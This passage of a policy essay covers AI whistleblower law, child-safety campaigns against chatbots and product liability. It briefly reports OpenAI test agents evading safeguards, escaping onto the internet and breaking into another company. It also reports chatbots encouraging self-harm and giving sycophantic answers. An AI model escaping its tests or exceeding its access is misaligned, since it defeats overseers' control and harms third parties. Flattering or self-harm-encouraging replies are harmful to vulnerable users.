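Many people who worry about their employer's conduct wait for a colleague to speak first. MacGann admits he waited for months. Gibson thinks tech companies responded to Haugen by restricting access to information and watching their employees more closely. Fewer people now see enough to tell the whole story, and those who come to Psst often have something important but "not enough to risk everything".

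Psst built its encrypted "safe" for these people. An employee deposits information, anonymously if they prefer, and can leave it there. Psst's staff compare it with what others have deposited. If a colleague has reported something similar, Psst's lawyers contact the employee and offer advice about going forward together, and the employee can decline. Gibson's team loosely modelled the safe on Callisto, a tool that matches college students' reports of sexual assault when they name the same attacker.

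Psst's staff do the matching, so they must be able to read at least part of what people deposit. Users therefore have to trust Psst as well as its encryption. Psst is developing software to do the matching instead.

Few people have used the safe so far. GIJN reported that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a trial version of the safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. Gibson could confirm only that the system had found at least one match.

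The safe suits harms like those Haugen exposed, which went on for years while many employees each saw a part of them. Employees at a frontier AI company may have much less time. The OpenAI team that found an agent breaking the rules in late May 2026 had about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. When a danger is urgent, being able to call a lawyer is more useful than the safe. Matching also protects employees less in a small safety team, where managers can easily guess who made a complaint.

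### Kokotajlo's equity and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. The company was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). When the press reported the agreements that May, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

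In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements and identified a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, they wrote, "whereas many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

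Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They had a strong case because an SEC rule already bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting to the agency. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's disclosure, the letter and the complaint with getting OpenAI and Anthropic to drop such terms and prompting five senators to question Altman. William Saunders, who also signed the letter, testified to the Senate. The employees won most of what they wanted on contracts, but the gap in the law remained.

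### The departures of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know who is right, but they point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former colleagues will have noticed.

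Jacob Coxon's resignation drew much more attention. On 8 September he announced on X that he was quitting Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views.

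Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company. He still held OpenAI shares, which a post like this could have cost him under the terms that Kokotajlo refused to sign. The 2024 campaign therefore probably reduced the financial risk of his criticism.

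Unlike Haugen, Coxon brought no documents. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he offered no emails or examples and named no project that anyone could shut down. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed nothing about the companies that was not already public. Coxon's own account supports Krietzberg. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

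Coxon instead had colleagues who publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger and Benton could confirm only that Coxon's fears were common inside the company. That is weaker evidence than Haugen's documents, which had shown what Facebook's managers knew, but it is still hard for Anthropic to dismiss as one man's opinion.

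Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal sent separate letters to OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Coxon had drawn publicity but had not supplied the facts needed for an investigation. Both letters asked about specific events the senators could investigate, in which OpenAI's agents had evaded its safeguards.

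Forlini saw one advantage in his vagueness. More employees may admit they are worried if they don't have to prove a case.

### Dangers that break no law

Haugen's complaints fit an existing law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. It protects employees of publicly traded companies when they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. Facebook was publicly traded, and Haugen said its own research contradicted what it had told investors.

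An AI lab employee may not be able to use that law. Anthropic was still preparing to go public when Coxon left. Even at a listed company, the employee would need to point to a misleading statement or a broken rule. A company that publicly says its product could be catastrophic, as several AI companies do, has not misled investors about that risk.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a lab whose tests show that its new model could plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get round, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company has broken the law at this point, though a creative prosecutor might find a crime after a disaster. If an employee reported the results in confidence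 to a government agency and the company fired her, she might have no legal remedy. Her case would be even weaker if the company had told the truth about its tests, because she would then be reporting little more than bad judgement.

Congress has closed this kind of gap before. For example, federal law protects railway workers who report hazardous safety conditions, whether or not their employer has broken a law.

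### One employee, several laws

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests got onto the internet and broke into another company. Suppose an OpenAI engineer in California had concluded in June that this could happen, she had warned her manager and then a federal agency, and OpenAI had fired her.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, so it cannot help her. It would otherwise suit her warning, because it protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if they do not identify a broken law.

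California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of the law. In June the agents have not broken into anything. Her lawyer could argue that such careless testing would lead to illegal hacking, but she might well lose. If she were a contractor she would have no claim, even though AI labs often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). New York's law would protect her better because it covers contractors and reports of dangers to the public.

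SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, came into force on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower clauses protect employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, CalMatters (2025) reported, so they may not cover an engineer who only maintains the test machines. If she qualifies, her warning must also concern a catastrophic risk, for which Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The July attack did far less harm than that, so she would have to persuade a court that she had reasonably feared something far worse.

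SB 53 might still help her indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and lets the state fine them for violating it. If OpenAI's tests didn't follow its framework, she would be reporting a violation of the law, and California's general whistleblower statute should then protect her whatever her job was.

Grassley's US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would give her the best chance. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress. Her warning is specific because it concerns particular tests and a particular way the agents could escape. Courts have not required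 a catastrophe before a danger counts as substantial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation and her legal costs.

But the words "failure to appropriately respond" would be an obstacle for her. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to remove them. They argue that the phrase makes an employee prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that even a superficial response would give the company a defence. OpenAI, for example, could have cited its 5 July repairs, even though they did not stop the attack.

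Congress had not passed the bill by June 2026. The engineer would probably have had no protection unless she worked in New York or could find a law that had been broken.

### The gaps in Grassley's bill

Even if the bill passes, it will do little for an employee who is still deciding whether to speak. It would make contracts that waive her rights unenforceable, but she may not know that, or may fear the cost of proving it in court. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting even when no court would enforce the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues want to copy the SEC's rule, under which a company breaks the law by imposing such an agreement. The SEC used that rule in a record number of cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and one penalty reached $18 million.

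The bill awards double lost pay but does not mention shares. Much of a frontier researcher's wealth may be in shares that she can sell only when the company arranges a sale, and courts might treat their value as too speculative to compensate. The researchers propose adding one sentence that makes it illegal to take back shares as retaliation. OpenAI threatened to do this in 2024, so it is strange for Congress to leave it out.

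The bill also doesn't cover many of the people who test models. Researchers at an independent evaluation organisation often work with a lab as partners, not as employees or paid contractors. If they found that the lab had reported its test results selectively, and the lab cut off their access, the bill would not protect them. Gitau and colleagues point to Sarbanes-Oxley, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary, and Congress later had to amend the law.

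### Is SB 53's protection real?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments to SB 53 left many insiders exposed to retaliation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which defined "employees" more broadly and set a lower bar for what they could report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, could not recall key details of the SB 53 amendments when the San Francisco Public Press interviewed him in November 2025.

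There are two good answers to this criticism. First, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel for concerns, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post workers' rights in the workplace. Second, the general California law still protects everyone else who reports a violation, and SB 53 gives them new violations to report.

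"Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for safety team members who fear a catastrophe, since they have a right they lacked before 2026. It is fairer for most other employees, including those who notice a serious danger that would cause fewer than 50 casualties.

### Trade secrets and the press

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, because a frontier model is worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government, and a resentful employee could take its design and claim to be acting in the public interest.

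Grassley's bill limits that risk by protecting only lawful reports to government officials, to Congress and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. An engineer who gives design secrets to a rival would get no protection. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill requires nothing of companies except that they not punish people who use these channels.

The same limit would leave out half of what Haugen did, because the bill would not protect reports to journalists or watchdog groups. The bill would not cover Coxon's post either, both because he addressed the public and because his fears were general. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are clearly futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. That seems a reasonable compromise for frontier AI, because an official who receives a warning may lack the expertise or power to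 act on it, and the employee then has nobody else to tell.

### Congress, New York and the companies

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lawmakers were still arguing over the contents of the defence bill at the start of December, Lau and colleagues reported. If neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to start again, as with KOSA.

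The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft was split into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The National Whistleblower Center (2025) and others had already opposed that idea in a December 2025 letter, warning that eliminating state laws would strip whistleblowers of critical protections.

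New York has gone further than Congress by asking insiders to report AI companies. Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert urging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at these companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. She can already use laws on data security and hacking, according to an analysis on the legal briefings website Mondaq. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Employees in New York who use the portal also have the protection of the state's broader whistleblower law. Employees in California can use the portal if their company does business in New York, but they may not have the same protection if their employer finds out.

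The companies have their own whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published one in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer found that it was general and offered few guarantees, and noted that complaints went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. By December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, and OpenAI later updated its policy. Koch wants companies to publish how many complaints they receive and what happens to them. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether managers act on warnings like the one from OpenAI's team in May 2026.

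Meta has taken a harder line. When its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams published a memoir, *Careless People*, the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. At a London event in late 2025, she stayed silent whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook and let the other speaker answer. She sued Meta in June 2026. Grassley's bill would stop AI companies from using arbitration agreements to keep whistleblowers' retaliation claims out of court, but it would not create a right to promote a book.

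## Parents and children's safety groups turn to chatbots

Bereaved parents can speak more freely than employees such as Wynn-Williams because they don't need internal documents and no employer can enforce a contract against them. Children's safety groups built much of their campaign against social media around these families, then used the same method on chatbots. A parent describes a child's death to reporters and legislators, and an advocacy group publishes a survey or product test to show that other children are at risk. A legislator then introduces a bill, often adapted from another state's, and parents return for the hearings and votes.

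### The groups that took up AI

Many of these organisations already knew each other from the campaign for KOSA. Fairplay, which has long opposed marketing to children, supported the bill alongside ParentsSOS, a group of families whose children died after being harmed online. Young people had their own organisations. Design It For Us, a youth coalition, took over from the advocacy group Accountable Tech in 2025. High school students in North Carolina founded the Young People's Alliance, which now works in several states and in Washington.

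Parents and children's safety groups mostly added chatbots to their existing campaigns. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 parents were still pressing the Senate to pass KOSA with its duty of care, and that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, named bills the committee would take up. In August the committee advanced KOSA and three AI bills covering chatbots, young people's privacy and toys, according to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026).

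In Britain, Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, founded 5Rights and led the campaign for the Children's Code, which California used as the model for its Age Appropriate Design Code. In 2025 5Rights published a design code for AI that children use.

### Two parents in the Senate

In September 2025 Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at 14, after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that his parents say sexually groomed him. Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 at 16, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Raine said ChatGPT had started as a homework helper and turned into "a confidant, and then a suicide coach", according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

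The two cases have different implications for the law. Character.AI's customers go there to talk to invented characters, so legislators can easily describe and restrict the product. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant from a frontier developer, and it became Adam's companion although no one sold it to him as one. A law that covers only products designed as companions might miss ChatGPT.

Both families also had chat logs, which recorded what a product told one child. Most social media campaigners lacked evidence of this kind. Haugen needed Facebook's own research to show how Instagram affected teenagers in general. Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026) reported that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in Adam's conversations, six times as often as he did. Chatbots usually write longer messages than their users, so the comparison is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it appears. The logs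 don't establish whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT, since a teenager already in despair may seek out a chatbot, but they do show how the product responded to a child in danger.

The testimony led Hawley to introduce the GUARD Act the next month, and the Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies had already made changes before the committee voted. After the families sued, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts when its system detected acute distress.

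### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

Testimony can't show how common a problem is, so for that campaigners rely on Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. The research organisation NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that April and May. It found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month.

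Those figures, the ones campaigners usually quote, include teenagers who tried a companion out of curiosity or for fun. About a third of all the teenagers surveyed had used one for social interaction or relationships, which could mean anything from practising conversation to romance. About a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, but 80 percent of users spent more time with their real friends than with companions. The survey is good evidence that companion use is widespread. But teenagers reported on themselves at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether companions made anyone lonelier or whether lonely teenagers were more likely to use them.

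California legislators worked from a lower estimate. Roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24 percent of them at least weekly and 11 percent daily, according to a Minnesota attorney general's report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2026) wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the campaigners, because a teenager can do homework with a chatbot and also confide in it, as Adam did.

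Product tests are the groups' other main source. Common Sense Media found that AI companions engaged in explicit sexual role-play and gave advice that encouraged violence or self-harm. One shared a recipe for napalm. Samara Gorton, a teenager who belongs to both Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, described the results in Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*. Tests like these show that safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail for ordinary users.

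The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. The Assembly committee cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted such models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that makes its model less sycophantic may lose customers.

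### North Carolina's task force

The Young People's Alliance has taken the method to its home state, North Carolina. The state's Child Fatality Task Force, a legislative commission, studies why children die and recommends laws. In 2025 the task force endorsed the Alliance's work on addictive social media algorithms but voted only to keep studying chatbots.

On 10 November 2026, Mick Tobin, a co-founder of the Alliance, told the task force about a 13-year-old in the state who had formed a relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot on a school laptop and come close to taking her own life. This is an allegation in a lawsuit that no court has yet decided. Tobin also said that people had linked more than 25 deaths to chatbots, though a link does not establish that chatbots caused them. PerezUribe Guinassi reported in *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable for risks* that the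 task force then called for legislation.

It recommends that only adults be able to use a chatbot's human-like features, such as claiming to be sentient, simulating friendship or romance, or nudging users to come back for company. It also recommends that the law cover the chatbots young people use most, and that families have "real recourse, including financial penalties and/or a duty of care". Members added the last phrase after arguing about how to hold companies accountable. The "and/or" would let legislators choose financial penalties without a duty of care, the provision that divided the House and Senate on KOSA.

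The Alliance's own bill would let the state attorney general seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation and let parents sue for $750 per user. Sydney Batch, who leads the Senate's Democrats, said $750 was "absolutely nothing" to a trillion-dollar company. Tobin replied that the total has no cap. A class action for 100,000 children could therefore cost a company $75 million, which would matter to a small companion app but not much to Google.

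The recommendation is not binding, but Batch valued it because legislators can cite it when they defend a bill. Jim Burgin, a Republican senator on the task force, plans to reintroduce his own chatbot bill, with licensing rules and a right to sue, so the idea has support in both parties.

### What the chatbot bills require

The bills in Congress and California combine rules that campaigners wrote for social media with others that make sense only for chatbots.

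| Bill | Stage reached | Familiar from social media bills | New for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Passed committee, April 2026 | Age verification | No AI companions for minors; chatbots must disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials; criminal penalties for sexual conduct with minors or soliciting self-harm |
| CHATBOT Act (US Senate) | Passed committee, August 2026 | Parents can set time limits and privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications | Several ideas from the SAFE KIDS Act |
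| SAFE KIDS Act (US Senate) | Introduced June 2026 | Risk assessments, audits, bans on advertising to children, consent before companies sell their data | No imitating emotion to isolate children or make them dependent; crisis protocols |
| SB 243 (California) | Signed 2025 | Reminders to take a break | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; suicide protocols |
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (California) | Signed September 2026 | Risk assessments, audits, parental controls, time limits | Crisis protocols; alerts to parents about self-harm; parental control over the chatbot's memory |

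Social media rules limit how long children use a product, what it shows them and who can contact them. A chatbot writes its own messages, so legislators can also regulate the content of those messages. The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 would have barred chatbots from claiming to be conscious or human, from discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety problem, and from suggesting that the child needed to return often.

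That draft also prohibited "excessively sycophantic" answers to children. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences with the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement, and counted it as excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The impairment test came from California's privacy law, which uses it to define "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they did not mean to make. Chatbots become flattering partly because people rate agreeable answers highly during training. The rule would be hard to apply because a court would have to distinguish an answer that keeps a child engaged from one that is merely polite.

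Some supporters thought California should have gone further. A teachers' union wanted to bar companies from programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego preferred a New York bill with stricter language. North Carolina's task force has since taken a similar position.

The bills also define a companion differently. Senators narrowed the GUARD Act after criticism, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) summarises it as now focusing on systems "designed to simulate emotional or interpersonal interactions". A company could say that it designed its assistant for work and study instead. California's definition covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which the Assembly committee says can include ChatGPT and Gemini. The California wording therefore suits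 the Raine case better.

The families have gained least in Washington on enforcement. Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative design and stop companies from using children's data to train models. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reported that the committee removed the bill's private right of action, which would have let families sue. SB 1119 keeps that right for children who suffer actual harm. Like KOSA, the federal bills will lapse in January if Congress has not passed them.

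### Google's bill in Colorado

Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots. Police examined Juliana's phone and found that the chatbots had started sexual conversations with her, and that she had at first asked them to stop. Montoya, who lives in Colorado, asked legislators there to make chatbots safer for children.

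One of them, Sean Camacho, told her that she could comment on his bill, but then she heard nothing for weeks, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). When the bill appeared in February 2026, she found no duty of care in it. A state health charity had helped write it, and an anonymous source told NPR that the charity had worked with Google. A Republican legislator, also anonymous, described turning down a Google lobbyist who was looking for a sponsor. NPR's sources found similar language in chatbot bills in at least ten states, many of which followed SB 243.

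Colorado's final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including products designed mainly for developers or researchers, products marketed for business productivity, and chatbots inside search engines. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. That seems doubtful for ChatGPT, which is plainly a consumer product, but more plausible for Gemini when it appears in Google's search engine. Camacho defended the exemptions as necessary for ordinary commercial uses, such as a theme park's customer service.

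Another clause requires companies to take "technically feasible measures" against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya against Character.AI, objects that the companies will decide what is feasible. She fears that the law could give them a new defence and leave children worse off than with no law. It is uncertain whether courts will interpret it that way, but campaigners have good reason to check a bill's exemptions before welcoming it.

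### The ballot measure that never reached voters

Common Sense Media tried negotiating directly with a company. In 2025 it sponsored AB 1064, a California bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed it that October because he thought it might effectively ban chatbots for minors.

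Common Sense Media then prepared a California ballot measure, and OpenAI prepared a competing one. CalMatters reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have barred children from some AI systems. Each provided that the measure with more votes would prevail. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require companies to use age assurance (technology that estimates or checks a user's age), stop advertising aimed at children, and prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance.

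Other children's groups were furious. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two California technology groups said the measure would protect companies from accountability. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with it. In a joint statement published by Fairplay (2026), Fairplay and Encode, an AI policy group, welcomed the decision and said that industry could not write its own rules for protecting children. The following month a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), one of its members, complained that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

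People in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition were shocked to learn that OpenAI was funding the campaign, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, and a nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing, discloses the company's sponsorship in the coalition's full name, but few people read such filings before joining a children's campaign.

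The sponsors dropped the measure, and the legislature took over its framework. On 26 March, Common Sense Media endorsed new bills by Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). Adam's mother, Maria Raine, testified for the bills in April. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119 on 28 August, three days before the final votes, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the announcement.

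Both organisations gained from the failed measure. Common Sense Media won OpenAI's support for audits, age assurance and limits on advertising, a few months after the company helped defeat AB 1064. The law that followed also lets harmed children sue. But it lacks AB 1064's strict test for keeping a chatbot away from children. Common Sense Media had also publicly divided its own side.

OpenAI avoided having to fight a stricter measure and could present itself as a supporter of regulation. It may also have gained a looser rule on chatbot memory. The June draft would have made chatbots delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to the use of memory. CBN describes the signed law as allowing parents to exclude this feature, which suggests that it can stay on until they do. In its letter, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and argued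 that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns over time. Gizmodo found it unclear whether lobbying by Altman had influenced any changes to the bill.

### Privacy, parental choice and moral panic

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, objects most strongly to age checks. To keep minors away from AI companions, a company has to find out which users are minors, so adults may have to identify themselves too. EFF argues that even the narrower GUARD Act creates serious problems for privacy, online speech and parental choice. Congressional researchers expect some companies to verify ages if KOSA becomes law, Biometric Update reported, even though the bill says it does not require them to.

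A separate California law offers a partial answer. From 2027, parents setting up a child's device will be able to enter an age bracket, which the device will pass to apps without identifying the child. Companies that run companion chatbots must treat this age bracket as their main evidence of age. The system works only if parents set it up correctly, and a teenager can borrow another device, but it collects far less data than scanning every user's identity card.

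It also resembles a proposal from one of the movement's critics, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) recommends an optional "child flag" on devices. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a need for regulation. But she thinks that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and that legislators are copying social media rules that never worked, including age verification, content restrictions and bans. She would also drop time limits, advertising bans and the language of addiction, and she thinks legislators are making a scapegoat of sycophancy.

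Ambrose argues persuasively against time limits, the weakest of the borrowed rules. The June draft of SB 1119 allowed a child one hour per conversation and two hours a day, but a teenager can ask a dangerous question in the first minute. The *Science* study weakens her argument on sycophancy. OpenAI agrees with her that AI "is not social media" but supports several of the rules she rejects.

Ambrose would rely more on parents, who know their children better than Congress does. Mullin (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, arguing that the act would impose a single federal model of parental control on all families. Teenagers differ in how much privacy they need, and some confide in a chatbot because they cannot trust their parents. An automatic alert to parents could save one child but expose another to punishment.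 The June draft of SB 1119 dealt with this only by requiring companies to tell children in advance that a parent might learn of a risk to their safety.

The bereaved parents answer that families could not make a choice they did not know they had. "So many of us parents did not understand the dangers back then," Maria Raine said at the signing. This is a good argument for safe default settings, which protect children whose parents have never opened the controls, but a weaker one for rules that informed parents cannot change.

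Free speech may be less of an obstacle for these bills than for KOSA. Rand Paul's objection to KOSA was about what people post, but no person writes a chatbot's messages. The Assembly committee points out that a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defence in Garcia's case, which the company later settled. Higher courts have not decided the question, and critics already call California's new laws a "First Amendment nightmare".

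### What the bills ask of frontier developers

From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Independent auditors will check whether the company complies, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. These requirements will also apply to frontier developers that run their own chatbots. Campaigners for frontier AI rules have long asked for checks before release, with the results reviewed by outsiders. In California, the family of a teenager who died helped to secure such checks for risks to minors.

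The assessment, however, concerns harm to children who use the chatbot. A developer does not have to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or deceive its testers. Like KOSA's design rules, the law does not apply to unreleased models. Its duties also fall on the company that operates the chatbot, so they may not apply to a laboratory that only supplies the model to a companion app.

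Most of the rules also leave out adults. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Gemini, was 36. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline. SB 243's suicide protocol covers users of every age, but SB 1119 is mainly about children, and business groups wanted it to stay focused on them. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) objected that some references to "users" might extend the bill to adults.

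State attorneys general have asked for more than the bills require. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about sycophantic and delusional answers. They asked the companies to test models before release, let outside researchers evaluate the models without retaliation, and protect employees who report problems. These measures would also help against catastrophic risks if the tests covered those risks. But the letter was only a request. SB 1119's auditors will check child safety, so they would have had no reason to examine the hacking tests that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

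## Product liability suits: from social media apps to chatbots and AI agents

In October 2026, several state attorneys general cited the escape of OpenAI's agents from their tests in lawsuits against the company, and in November California's attorney general sued over the testing alone. None of them needed SB 1119's auditors to challenge the tests. They built on the work of private lawyers, who had spent five years persuading judges that an app's maker can be liable for designing it badly.

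### What a plaintiff has to show

A car has a manufacturing defect if a worker fits its brakes badly. It has a design defect if engineers designed the model with brakes that are too small. The company can then be liable even though the factory followed the plans.

American courts mostly use two tests for a design defect. In one, they consider whether the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In the other, they weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, and plaintiffs usually have to describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. Under either test, plaintiffs must also show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury. Many also claim negligence, which requires showing that the company was careless.

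Social media companies tried to end these cases before a court applied either test. They argued that an app is not a product, and they relied on Section 230, which defeats most suits over what other people post. A mother who sued Instagram over a stranger's post praising anorexia would probably lose, but she would have a better chance if she sued over a feature Instagram built, especially one the company could change without removing anyone's post.

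### From a speed filter to $17 billion

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. One of them had just opened Snapchat, which had a filter that showed the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The parents of two of the men sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

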